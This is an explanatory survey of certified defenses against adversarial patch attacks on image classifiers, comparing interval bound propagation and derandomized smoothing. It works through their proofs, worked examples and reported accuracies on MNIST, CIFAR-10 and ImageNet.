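# Certified defenses against adversarial patches: ablation, small receptive fields, masking and interval bounds compared

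## Adversarial patches and what a certificate guarantees

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a small region of the image that an attacker fills with pixels of their choosing to make the label wrong. Some defenses only make this harder, while a certified defense comes with a proof, specific to each image, that no patch up to a stated size can succeed. Since 2020, researchers have found several quite different ways to get such a proof, though they mostly agree on what the attacker may do and how to score a defense.

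Earlier attacks on classifiers mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice, which is hard to do to a physical object. A patch changes only a few pixels, but by any amount, so an attacker can print one and place it in a scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, and the network VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster", with 99% confidence. They made the sticker by pasting a candidate onto many training images at random positions, sizes and angles, and repeatedly adjusting its pixels in small steps to raise the "toaster" score. The resulting sticker works in scenes the attacker has never seen. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, instead tailored each patch to a single image. Their patches covered 3% of the pixels and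 made the standard network ResNet-50 mislabel 99.9% of the photographs they tried from ImageNet, a large benchmark.

*AdvScene* (2026) explains that a printed patch must still work after being printed and photographed, and under changes in viewpoint, distance and light. Certified defenses assume the attacker controls the patch's digital pixels directly. This assumption is conservative, because the proof covers any pixel values inside the patch, including whatever the camera records of a sticker. However, the sticker must stay within the size limit, and one that takes up 2% of the frame takes up about 8% when the camera is half as far away.

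### The threat model

A threat model lists what the attacker can do and what each side knows. The usual one for patch defenses allows one square patch with any content, anywhere on the image, including on top of the object. The attacker knows everything about the defense, including the network's weights, and succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. The defender knows an upper bound on the patch's size but not its position. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still assumes a single square patch of this kind.

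Write x for the clean image, p for a grid of the same size that holds 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and z for the attacker's pixels. The attacked image is then

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The set A(x) contains every x′ that the attacker can reach by varying p and z, and it is far too large to search. A 5×5 patch fits into a 32×32 image at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, which is manageable, but 25 pixels with three colour channels of 256 levels each allow roughly 10^180 fillings at every one of those positions. A proof has to deal with the fillings all at once.

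The guarantee holds only if the real patch is no larger than the defender assumed, but setting the size bound too high means fewer images get a certificate. A proof for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) note in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. Long thin patches and several patches at once need extra work.

### Defenses that broke

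Researchers wanted proofs after bad experience with defenses that had none. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) observed that neighbouring pixels differ sharply inside a typical patch. Their defense measures those differences, selects the 15×15 blocks where the average difference exceeds a threshold, and suppresses the sharply changing pixels there before the classifier runs. Despite its name, it is unrelated to derandomized smoothing, which is a certified method. On 299×299 photographs with a 42×42 patch, about 2% of the area, they reported that the same network had 70.9% accuracy with the defense and 11% without it.

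The attacker had optimized those patches against the undefended network. Chiang and colleagues first reproduced the good result, with 78% accuracy in their own setup. When they then let the attacker optimize the patch through the smoothing step as well, accuracy fell to 14%. They attacked digital watermarking the same way. That defense, published by Jamie Hayes in 2018, locates regions with unusually strong influence on the classifier's error and masks them out.

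| Patch size | Gradient smoothing, attacker ignores it | Gradient smoothing, attacker accounts for it | Watermarking, attacker ignores it | Watermarking, attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52×52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60×60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The attacker in these tests could place patches only in the corners of the image. An attacker who could place them anywhere would leave the accuracies the same or lower them.

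Later empirical defenses (those that rest on tests alone) have a more mixed record. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven defenses for object detectors, which are networks that locate and name objects. Attacks designed around the defense got past several of the empirical ones. One called PAD held up fairly well, apparently because it relies on a large segmentation model that is hard to optimize through, but this result covers only the attacks tried so far. Still, under a standard patch attack, the best empirical defenses kept average precision, a detection score, above 80%, while the two certified defenses in the comparison reached about 70%, so someone who worries only about known attacks might reasonably prefer an empirical defense.

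### What certified accuracy measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the defender can prove the guarantee. Papers also call this "provable accuracy" or "certified robust accuracy".

A certificate can guarantee recovery or detection. Certified recovery means that the defended model returns the true label for every x′ in A(x). Certified detection requires only that the model either return the true label for each x′ or raise an alert. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as a warning for every harmful patched version of the image. Detection is the weaker guarantee because an attacker can still force alerts. "Certified accuracy" on its own usually refers to recovery.

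To compute it, the defender takes a clean test image with a known label and runs a check that belongs to the particular defense. If the image passes, a theorem guarantees the right answer on the whole of A(x), and nobody has to run an attack. This gives an ordering:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the strongest allowed attack ≤ accuracy under any one attack.

People want the middle quantity, but it is generally intractable to compute. The right-hand bound may be very loose, as the 78% for gradient smoothing was. The left-hand bound can also be loose, because an image may fail the check even though no patch could cause it to be misclassified.

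Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against 42×42 patches, which happens to nearly match the 14% accuracy that gradient smoothing retained under the informed attack. The certified figure is a lower bound that holds against every attack within the threat model, while the 14% is an upper bound that a new attack could lower. On clean images, the certified model was much less accurate, at about 44% against 71% for gradient smoothing.

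Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may choose to change nothing, so A(x) includes the clean image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the pixels. For the 21.8% of images that make up the difference, the model classifies the clean image correctly, but there is no proof either way of whether a patch could make it fail.

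The guarantees above apply to test images with known labels. A camera in use delivers unlabeled images, some of which may already contain a patch. For these, certified accuracy only estimates how often the defense will hold, provided the new images resemble the test set. PatchCleanser states that it does not aim to guarantee individual images in deployment. MRCert aims to do so with a certificate that the system can issue for an unlabeled image that may already contain a patch. This stronger guarantee covers fewer images. With 16×16 patches on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues certify 57.8% of clean images, but only 38.7% of clean images are sure to keep a certificate after any allowed patch.

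### Datasets and patch sizes

Three labelled image datasets recur in this literature. ImageNet has 1.3 million training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually resize the photographs to 224×224 pixels. ImageNette is a much easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes.

Papers normally give the patch size as a share of the image's pixels.

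| Images | Share of pixels | Square patch |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNette, 224×224 | 1% | about 22×22 |
| ImageNet and ImageNette, 224×224 | 2% | about 32×32 |
| ImageNet and ImageNette, 224×224 | 3% | about 39×39 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 0.4% | 2×2 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 2.4% | 5×5 |

These are still the standard settings, and *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses all five. A patch's size in pixels means little without the size of the image. The 42×42 patch on a 299×299 image covers the same 2% as a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image. Many recent defenses enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 before classifying them, which turns a 5×5 patch into about 35×35. The 32-pixel patch in the MRCert experiments on CIFAR-10 is thus slightly smaller than the usual 5×5 patch after enlargement.

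### How a patch reaches the prediction

A convolutional network computes a grid of features from the image and combines the evidence they carry. The receptive field of a feature is the part of the input image that can influence it. In ResNet-50 this measures 483×483 pixels, larger than the whole 224×224 image, so a patch falls inside the receptive field of most features wherever the attacker puts it. (Its influence does fade towards the edge of the field.)

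A local score is the evidence for a class from a single feature or from one partly erased copy of an image. When Xiang and colleagues classified each feature separately on ImageNet, the 3% patches raised the share of features assigned to a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%. Some scores for the attacker's class also became extremely large, and a few such scores can outweigh all the others in a plain average.

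A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into square tokens, often 16×16 pixels, and relates them by attention, which lets every token draw information from every other. In an unmodified ViT, a patch in one token can therefore affect the representation of the whole image.

Defenders can confine a patch's influence by withholding pixels. Ablation erases all of an image except a small region, such as a column or a block. Masking hides a small region of the image or feature map and keeps the rest. When either method alters the image itself, an ordinary network, called the base classifier, labels the altered copies. Vision transformers (ViTs) cope well with ablation because the defender can leave out the tokens that have no visible pixels, as *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) does.

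In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues counted 17 certified defenses from about three years of work and traced them to three core techniques. The defenses all rely on the fact that a patch of bounded size can corrupt only a limited part of the evidence. In an ablation defense, for example, the defender might make 32 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, each keeping only a four-pixel-wide column that starts at a different position. A 5×5 patch touches at most 8 of these columns, so the attacker cannot change the votes from the other 24. In a network with small receptive fields, a similar count bounds the number of features the patch can touch. Masking defenses use a covering mask set, chosen so that at least one mask hides the entire patch, although the defender cannot tell in advance which one. Interval bound propagation uses the whole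 image. It lets the patch's pixels range over all possible values, keeps the others fixed, and bounds how far the final scores can move.

Every family except interval bounds then needs an aggregation rule, which combines local scores or masked predictions into one label that the part affected by the patch cannot change. The choice of pieces matters as much as the rule. Smaller pieces confine the patch's effect more tightly, but they are harder to classify because each shows less of the image. A column four pixels wide, for example, contains little that would identify a dog.

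## Interval bounds: tracking pixel ranges through the network

Researchers developed interval bound propagation around 2018 to defend against attacks that change every pixel slightly. In 2020 Chiang and colleagues adapted it to patches, producing the first certified patch defense. The defended model is an ordinary network that labels a new image in one pass, without voting or masking. Training the network and computing the proofs take extra work.

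### From pixel ranges to a proof

We assume that pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and, for now, that the patch sits at one known location. Every pixel inside the patch gets the range [0, 1], because the attacker may choose any value there. Every pixel outside it gets a zero-width range at its actual value. The defender uses these ranges to compute a range for each unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the class scores.

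Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the ranges that enter a layer, c = (u + l)/2 their midpoints and r = (u − l)/2 their half-widths. A linear or convolutional layer with weights W and biases b gives outputs between

Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are there because an output is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. Activation functions that never decrease are easier. For ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, the defender simply applies the function to both ends of the range.

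After the last layer, every class has a range of possible scores. If t is the true class and y is another class, the guaranteed margin is

m_y = l_t − u_y,

the lowest possible score of the true class minus the highest possible score of the other. If m_y is at least zero for every y, no filling of the patch at this location can put another class ahead. The calculation covers all the fillings at once and takes only about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary pass.

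The defender does not know the location, so the calculation has to run once for each possible location, and the smallest margin counts:

m_y(all) = min over locations of m_y(location).

An image is not certified if the margin is negative at even one patch location. An n×n patch fits into an s×s image at (s − n + 1)² locations, so there are 729 locations for a 2×2 patch on a 28×28 image. Other patch shapes need no new theory, since only the list of pixels with the range [0, 1] changes.

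### Why the bounds are loose

The ranges are always valid, but they can be much wider than necessary. Take an image of three pixels in which the patch covers only x1, so that x1 lies in [0, 1], while x2 = 0.6 and x3 = 0.5. Let the network compute two scores:

z1 = 0.5x1 − 0.3x2 + 0.2x3
z2 = 0.5x1

With the known pixels filled in, z1 = 0.5x1 − 0.08 and z2 = 0.5x1. Their difference z1 − z2 is −0.08 whatever value the attacker gives x1, so class 2 always has the higher score.

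Separate intervals lose this connection. They put z1 in [−0.08, 0.42] and z2 in [0, 0.5], which puts z1 − z2 in [−0.58, 0.42]. The upper end would require x1 to be 1 in the formula for z1 and 0 in the formula for z2. If class 2 is the true class, its guaranteed margin is 0 − 0.42 = −0.42, so the image fails the check even though no attack on it exists.

If z1 and z2 are the final class scores, the problem is easy to fix by subtracting one class's weights from the other's before applying the interval formula, as Chiang and colleagues do. The two coefficients of x1 then cancel, and the bound becomes exactly −0.08.

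The trick does not help when z1 and z2 are hidden units. Suppose each goes through a ReLU and the next layer takes the difference. The intervals after the ReLU are [0, 0.42] and [0, 0.5], so the bound on the difference is [−0.5, 0.42], while the true range is [−0.08, 0]. After one hidden layer, the bound is more than eleven times as wide as the true range, and the next layer starts from this bound.

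### Training against the certificate

The bounds are generally loose, so Chiang and colleagues train the network to make them tight enough to use. Standard training feeds the class scores into the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the true class has the highest score. Certificate training uses the negated margins, −m, in place of the scores. The true class's entry is always zero, so the loss falls as the margins over the other classes rise above zero. Certificate training is unstable if it begins with the full ranges. On MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, the ranges therefore start at zero width and grow to full width over the first 61 of 100 passes through the training data.

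The most thorough version computes the margins at every patch location for every training image. The authors also tried two cheaper versions:

- Random training uses only a few randomly chosen locations per image.
- Guided training adds a U-net, a network that produces a map from an image. Here the map predicts the margin for each location and class. The procedure then draws one location per class, favouring those with low predicted margins, and corrects the U-net with the margins it actually finds there.

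Guided training makes sense because the minimum for each class comes from one location, which means ten classes have at most ten worst locations in total. Certification checks every location however the network was trained, so a shortcut in training can reduce the number of certified images but cannot make a certificate wrong.

The MNIST results below are averages over three small networks, one of them fully connected and the others with two and four convolutional layers.

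| Locations used in training | 2×2 clean | 2×2 certified | 2×2 GPU-hours | 5×5 clean | 5×5 certified | 5×5 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.5% | 91.5% | 37 | 92.0% | 60.4% | 34 |
| 1 random | 98.5% | 82.9% | 0.2 | 96.9% | 24.1% | 0.3 |
| 5 random | 98.6% | 86.6% | 0.3 | 95.8% | 42.1% | 0.3 |
| 10 random | 98.6% | 87.7% | 0.3 | 95.6% | 49.6% | 0.4 |
| 10 guided | 98.6% | 88.9% | 2.2 | 95.0% | 53.1% | 2.6 |

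The GPU-hours are averages of the times that Chiang and colleagues list for each network. Their summary table gives only 9.3 and 8.4 hours for training on all locations, but these appear to be elapsed hours on four GPUs. Levine and Feizi quote the 8.4 as GPU-hours when they compare it with the 1.0 GPU-hour that their smoothing method needed on MNIST, so the difference in compute was probably about four times larger than they stated.

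For 2×2 patches, training on ten random locations comes within four points of the full method in about a hundredth of the training time. For 5×5 patches, the gap is eleven points. Guided training with the U-net closes some of that gap but takes about seven times as long as random sampling. Chiang and colleagues also tried merging the ranges of neighbouring locations after the first layer. This cut training time by about a third, but the trade-off between accuracy and training time was worse than with guided training.

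When training time is limited, training on only some patch locations can certify more images because it leaves time to train a bigger network. Training a wide five-layer network on all locations of CIFAR-10 images would have taken almost 15 days. Training it on 20 random locations took 15.4 hours, and it certified more images than any of the small networks trained on all locations. However, random training seems to rely on convolution. With one random location per image and 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks certified around 30% of images and the fully connected one only 3%. This is probably because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere, so training at one location also helps at the others.

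After certificate training, the bounds are fairly tight. When Chiang and colleagues attacked a trained MNIST model with 5×5 patches, it classified 66.1% of images correctly, close to its certified accuracy of 62.0%. An undefended model classified only 3.3% correctly under the same attack. Better bounds could therefore add only a few points for these small networks. Most of the lost accuracy comes from the restrictions that training puts on the network. These restrictions were still worthwhile on MNIST, where the interval method certified 60.4% of images against 5×5 patches, compared with 52.4% for Levine and Feizi's method, although theirs had higher clean accuracy.

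The method also extends to sparse attacks, in which the attacker may change any k pixels, adjacent or not. Only the first layer needs a new formula. Changing a pixel moves its value by at most 1, so the range of a first-layer unit is its normal output plus or minus the sum of its k largest absolute weights. One pass covers every choice of pixels. With a fully connected network on MNIST, certified accuracy was 90.8% for four arbitrary pixels, close to the 91.5% for a 2×2 patch, although the sparse attacker has far more options. A convolutional network with 3×3 windows reached only 75.9%. For such a network, the formula assumes that all four changes can fall in every window at once, where they make up nearly half of the pixels.

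### Why it did not reach ImageNet

Chiang and colleagues thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet. One obstacle is the number of possible patch locations, which rises from 784 for a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 to 193² = 37,249 for a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image. The calculation for each location is also larger. Training on a random sample of locations avoids most of this computation, but certification has to cover every location. The proof must also succeed at every one of them for an image to be certified. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021), a seven-layer MNIST network passed the check at 97% of individual 2×2 locations, but only 81% of images passed at all 729.

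Depth is probably a bigger problem than the number of passes, since 37,249 passes per image would be slow but feasible. The slack in the worked example arose in a single hidden layer, and networks for ImageNet have dozens. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain that the approximations at ReLU units compound from layer to layer and often leave the final bounds too loose to prove anything. Fischer and colleagues also tested a nine-layer network, which certified 66% of the MNIST images. That network was also wider and somewhat less accurate, so depth may not account for the whole drop. On CIFAR-10 the two networks certified almost the same share of images.

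Training can keep the bounds tight only by reducing accuracy. The wide five-layer network reaches about 89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with normal training, but its best version for 5×5 patches had 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy. A similar loss on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, would leave few correctly classified images to certify.

Certified training in general is still done at a small scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports results for a seven-layer convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 64×64 images. Its attacks also differ from patch attacks because they can change every pixel slightly, with each pixel value on TinyImageNet moving by at most 1/255.

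### Tighter bounds

Researchers have developed several ways to track how units vary together. Fischer and colleagues used zonotopes, which express every unit in terms of shared unknowns. In the worked example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1. Then z1 = 0.17 + 0.25e and z2 = 0.25 + 0.25e, and subtracting z2 from z1 cancels e and leaves the exact answer, −0.08. A zonotope loses precision only at a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, as z1 could here.

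Zonotopes take more computation than intervals, so Fischer and colleagues reused work between patch locations. They first prove that every value in a region at some middle layer leads to the right label. If the values for a new patch location fall inside this region, the proof for that location can stop there. This made certification up to twice as fast without losing any certificates. In August 2026 Das and colleagues studied when such reuse saves time. Their tests again included 2×2 patches at every location. In the early layers, different locations often leave different ReLU units undecided. A region that covers all the locations is then usually too large to prove anything about, and reuse can even slow the work down. The study reports no new certified accuracy for patches.

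Tighter methods bound each unit above and below by linear functions of the input. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes intervals and zonotopes as less precise than these methods but very fast, and therefore popular in training. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) combined linear bounds with a more general version of the sparse formula that also handles colour images. For one convolutional MNIST network, an exact method proved that 94 of the first 100 test images were safe against any change to a single pixel. The new bounds alone could not prove this for any of them, or for any image on the CIFAR-10 network, but adding them to an exact verifier made it about three times faster on its hardest tests. Chiang and colleagues had certified 96% of MNIST images against one changed pixel with plain intervals.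 The difference is probably due to training, since they trained their network against the bound they used to certify it, while Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used existing networks.

*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent attempt at tighter bounds for patches. It bounds the products of pairs of units as well as the units themselves, which preserves much of the information that intervals discard. It also includes the patch's position in a single optimization problem, so it needs no separate proof for each location. On an adversarially trained network, it verified 91% of the samples, while existing methods verified at most 70%.

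These figures are not comparable with the certified accuracies above, because the attacker is weaker. Nakagawa and colleagues divide the image into fixed, non-overlapping groups of pixels. The attacker picks a limited number of groups and may change each only up to a set total amount. A real patch can straddle several groups and may contain anything. The method also scales poorly, because it needs a matrix with a row and a column for every input value and every unit. For a 224×224 colour image, the input values alone would give the matrix more than 20 billion entries.

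## Derandomized smoothing: votes from mostly erased copies of the image

Interval bounds become very loose in deep networks because they track the patch's effect through every layer. Levine and Feizi avoided this problem by treating the network as a black box. Their defense, derandomized smoothing, takes a vote among ablated copies of the image, each of which keeps only a narrow strip or a small block. A patch can affect only the copies whose retained region it overlaps, so the proof relies on counting those copies, regardless of the network's depth. Against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, the method certified 57.6% of test images with 83.8% clean accuracy, while interval bounds certified 30.3% with 47.8% clean accuracy.

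### From scattered pixels to strips and blocks

The method grew out of a defense against sparse attacks that change up to ρ pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, kept k randomly chosen pixels of an image, erased the rest, and had a base classifier label what remained. The defended model returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give over all such random choices. If the image has d pixels, a random choice includes at least one attacked pixel with probability

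q = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. When the choice misses every attacked pixel, the clean and the attacked image give the same ablated copy and therefore the same label. The attack can thus shift the probability of any label by at most q. A label whose probability on the clean image is above 0.5 + q keeps its majority on the attacked one.

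An m×m patch is a sparse attack with ρ = m², so this certificate also covers patches, but poorly. With 25 retained pixels on CIFAR-10 and a 5×5 patch, q is about 0.46, and the base classifier must return the true label for more than 96% of the copies. Only 13.3% of images met this condition. With 50 retained pixels, q rises to about 0.72 and the required share exceeds 100%, so no image can get a certificate.

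The calculation is this pessimistic because it allows for 25 attacked pixels scattered over the whole image, whereas a patch's pixels are adjacent. Levine and Feizi illustrate the difference with a 3×3 patch on an 8×8 image. Four scattered pixels include at least one from the patch with probability 0.463. A 2×2 block also has four pixels, but it overlaps the patch at only 16 of its 64 possible positions, a probability of 0.25. Adjacent pixels tend to fall inside or outside the patch together, so a base classifier that is shown adjacent pixels can see far more of the image at the same risk. A four-pixel-wide column of a CIFAR-10 image contains 128 pixels and overlaps a 5×5 patch with probability 0.25, about half the risk calculated for 25 scattered pixels.

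Column ablation keeps a vertical strip s pixels wide and erases everything else. A strip that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image of width w gives w copies, one for each horizontal starting position. Block ablation keeps an s × s block instead, and an image of height h and width w gives h × w copies, one for each pixel position.

The base classifier must distinguish erased pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi therefore give the network six input channels instead of three: red, green, blue, and one minus each of these. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), while an erased pixel is zero in all six. The channels of a real colour always add up to 3, so no colour has the same encoding as an erased pixel. Apart from the extra channels, the network is a standard ResNet, which they train on ablated images.

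For each copy, the classifier votes for every class whose score reaches a threshold θ. The scores add up to 1, so with θ = 0.3 it can vote for up to three classes or abstain. Abstaining helps a lot on MNIST, where many strips are completely black and the classifier would otherwise vote for an arbitrary digit. Against 5×5 patches, column ablation certified at most 53.2% of MNIST images with the threshold and 22.2% without it. The threshold adds less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10, possibly because a strip of a natural photograph nearly always contains some information.

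### The two theorems

Let n_c be the number of votes for class c on the clean image. The defended model returns the class with the most votes and breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed numbering.

The theorem for columns concerns an m×m patch and strips of width s. If

n_c ≥ n_c′ + [c > c′] + 2(m + s − 1) for every other class c′,

then the defended model returns c on every image that differs from the clean one only inside a single m×m patch. The square bracket is 1 if c comes after c′ in the numbering and 0 otherwise. The theorem for blocks is the same with 2(m + s − 1)² in place of 2(m + s − 1).

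To prove the column version, suppose the patch occupies pixel columns i to i + m − 1. A strip starting at j occupies columns j to j + s − 1, so it overlaps the patch exactly when j lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. That range contains m + s − 1 starting positions. If part of the range falls off the left edge, it wraps around to the right edge and the number of positions stays the same.

Δ denotes this number. Strips that do not overlap the patch contain the same pixels in the clean and attacked images, so their votes cannot change. Among the Δ strips that do overlap it, class c can lose at most Δ votes and class c′ can gain at most Δ, so the lead of c over c′ shrinks by at most 2Δ. The condition leaves c with a lead of at least zero, or at least one if c would lose a tie, so c still wins. A block has to overlap the patch both horizontally and vertically. There are m + s − 1 suitable starting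 positions in each direction, so (m + s − 1)² blocks overlap the patch.

The proof assumes only that the base classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. With a bad classifier, the method produces few certificates, but they are still valid.

### Two worked counts

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got their best results with columns four pixels wide. A 5×5 patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 columns, so the winner needs a lead of 16 votes, or 17 if it would lose a tie. Suppose that each column casts one vote and only two classes receive any:

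| Votes on the clean image | Lead | After the patch moves eight votes | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 7 | 18 | 17 to 15 | Yes |
| 24 to 8 | 16 | 16 to 16 | Only if the winner comes first in the numbering |
| 23 to 9 | 14 | 15 to 17 | No |

An image that fails this test may still be safe. The count assumes that all eight touched columns voted for the winner, but there may be no patch location where this is true. A tighter test counts the votes separately at each location. The count also assumes that the attacker can make a touched column vote for any label, even when the patch covers only the column's outermost pixels.

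The ImageNet experiments used columns 25 pixels wide and 42×42 patches on images 299 pixels wide. The patch touches 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 299 columns, so the winning class needs a lead of 132 or 133 votes. If only two classes receive votes, the narrowest split that passes is 216 to 83. The patch can affect 22% of the votes, slightly less than the 25% on CIFAR-10, yet the method certified only 13.9% of ImageNet images. The cause is probably the base classifier, which has to choose among 1,000 classes using a twelfth of the image.

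### Why counting every copy helps

With random pixels, the defender can only estimate the probabilities. The best setting for sparse attacks on MNIST keeps 45 of 784 pixels, and there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose them, so the defender classifies a random sample of 10,000 to 100,000 copies. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 columns, so 32 forward passes give the exact vote count. The certificate then holds with certainty, hence the name "derandomized".

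To measure the benefit of full enumeration, Levine and Feizi also ran column ablation with random sampling. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images and 5×5 patches, full enumeration certified 58.08% of images, or 57.36% without the vote threshold. Random sampling certified at most 50.38%.

Sampling error probably explains little of this gap, since 10,000 draws from only 32 columns estimate the vote shares to within about a percentage point. The sampling procedure's stricter condition for certification seems to matter more. The procedure bounds only the winner's share, so the certificate must hold even if all the other votes go to one rival. The winner therefore needs more than half of the votes plus the eight that the patch can spoil, or at least 25 of 32. With exact counts for every class, 21 votes are enough if no rival has more than four.

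### How wide the strip should be

A wider strip is easier to classify, but the patch touches more of the strips. These are the validation results for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, with θ = 0.3 wherever the defender counts all the columns:

| Column width | Columns touched, of 32 | Clean accuracy | Certified, all columns counted | Certified, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.58% | 50.94% | 38.16% |
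| 2 | 6 | 77.70% | 54.14% | 41.98% |
| 4 | 8 | 84.04% | 58.08% | 49.56% |
| 6 | 10 | 87.90% | 56.26% | 50.38% |
| 8 | 12 | 90.68% | 52.90% | 48.94% |
| 11 | 15 | 92.26% | 45.12% | 43.28% |

Clean accuracy rises all the way down the table, while certified accuracy peaks at width 4. Going from width 4 to width 6 lowers certified accuracy by less than two points and raises clean accuracy by almost four, so many users might prefer the wider strip. At width 11, the winning class must lead by at least 30 votes out of 32, and 45% of images still pass. At width 12, the patch would touch half of the columns, so even a unanimous vote could not certify any class but the first in the numbering.

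Levine and Feizi tried patches up to 9×9, larger than the standard 5×5, and the best width was about the same for all of them. One trained network can therefore be used for several patch sizes, with only the required lead in votes changing.

Blocks did slightly worse than columns. A 12×12 block gave 86.66% clean and 55.66% certified accuracy. A 5×5 patch touches 16² = 256 of the 1,024 blocks, the same 25% as for columns of width 4, and each block shows a few more pixels than a column. The difference may come from how the votes are distributed across the image. Blocks also need 1,024 passes per image, and in Levine and Feizi's measurements they took about 28 times as long as columns. The gap in certified accuracy was larger on MNIST, with 53.2% for columns and 44.0% for blocks. Rows reached 45.3%, so the direction of the strip also matters for handwritten digits. Columns are vulnerable to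 a short patch as wide as the image, because it touches every column.

Derandomized smoothing can also show the base classifier several separate regions at once. On MNIST, two 4×4 blocks certified 43.4% of images, nearly as many as the best single block, but two columns certified at most 39.2%. Separate regions show more of the digit, but the patch is more likely to overlap at least one of them.

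### Refinements of the vote

The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy was much milder on ImageNet. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, which uses transformers as base classifiers, widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2%. Certified accuracy against 32×32 patches only fell from 38.3% to 38.2%, although the patch then touched 68 of 224 columns instead of 50. The paper also reports 18.3% certified accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 14.0% for the original 2020 version, and attributes the improvement to better choice of when to stop training.

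The defender does not have to use every starting position. With a column at every tenth position, the same paper certified 36.9% of images against patches covering 2% of the pixels, close to the 38.3% for the full set. It also certified 36.9% against 1% patches, well below the full set's 43.8%. This is probably because the smaller patch can change as many votes as the larger one. The 1% patch is 23 pixels wide and overlaps columns from 41 neighbouring starting positions, while the 2% patch is 32 pixels wide and overlaps columns from 50, but either range contains at most five multiples of ten.

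*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduces MajorCert, which combines three voters that use rows, columns and blocks. Each voter counts the labels predicted for its own copies and returns one label, and the majority of the three labels wins. For every patch location, MajorCert works out which labels the patch could force on each voter and then checks all the combinations. For example, if a patch can change only the block voter's label, the row and column voters still outvote it.

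On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, MajorCert reached 88.1% clean and 57.8% certified accuracy, compared with 84.2% and 57.1% for derandomized smoothing in the same experiments. Most of the gain is in clean accuracy, and MajorCert takes 1,088 passes per image, compared with 32 for columns alone.

Voting also works for semantic segmentation, in which a network must label every pixel of an image, including the erased ones. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) first uses an inpainting network to guess what the erased area contained. An existing segmentation network can then label the filled-in image without retraining.

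One version cuts the image into strips as wide as the patch and shows each strip in exactly one of five copies. A patch overlaps at most two neighbouring strips, so it can change at most two of the five votes on a pixel. If all five votes agree, at least three will stay the same, so a patch cannot change the pixel's label. On ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with 150 classes, the method certified 46% of pixels on average against a patch covering 0.5% of the image.

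These votes can also certify an image that may already contain a patch, a use that Zhou and colleagues credit to Yatsura's group in their work on MRCert. If the received image passes the vote test, every image that differs from it by one patch gets the same label. The clean original is one of these images, so the defended model would give it that label too, although the label may be wrong.

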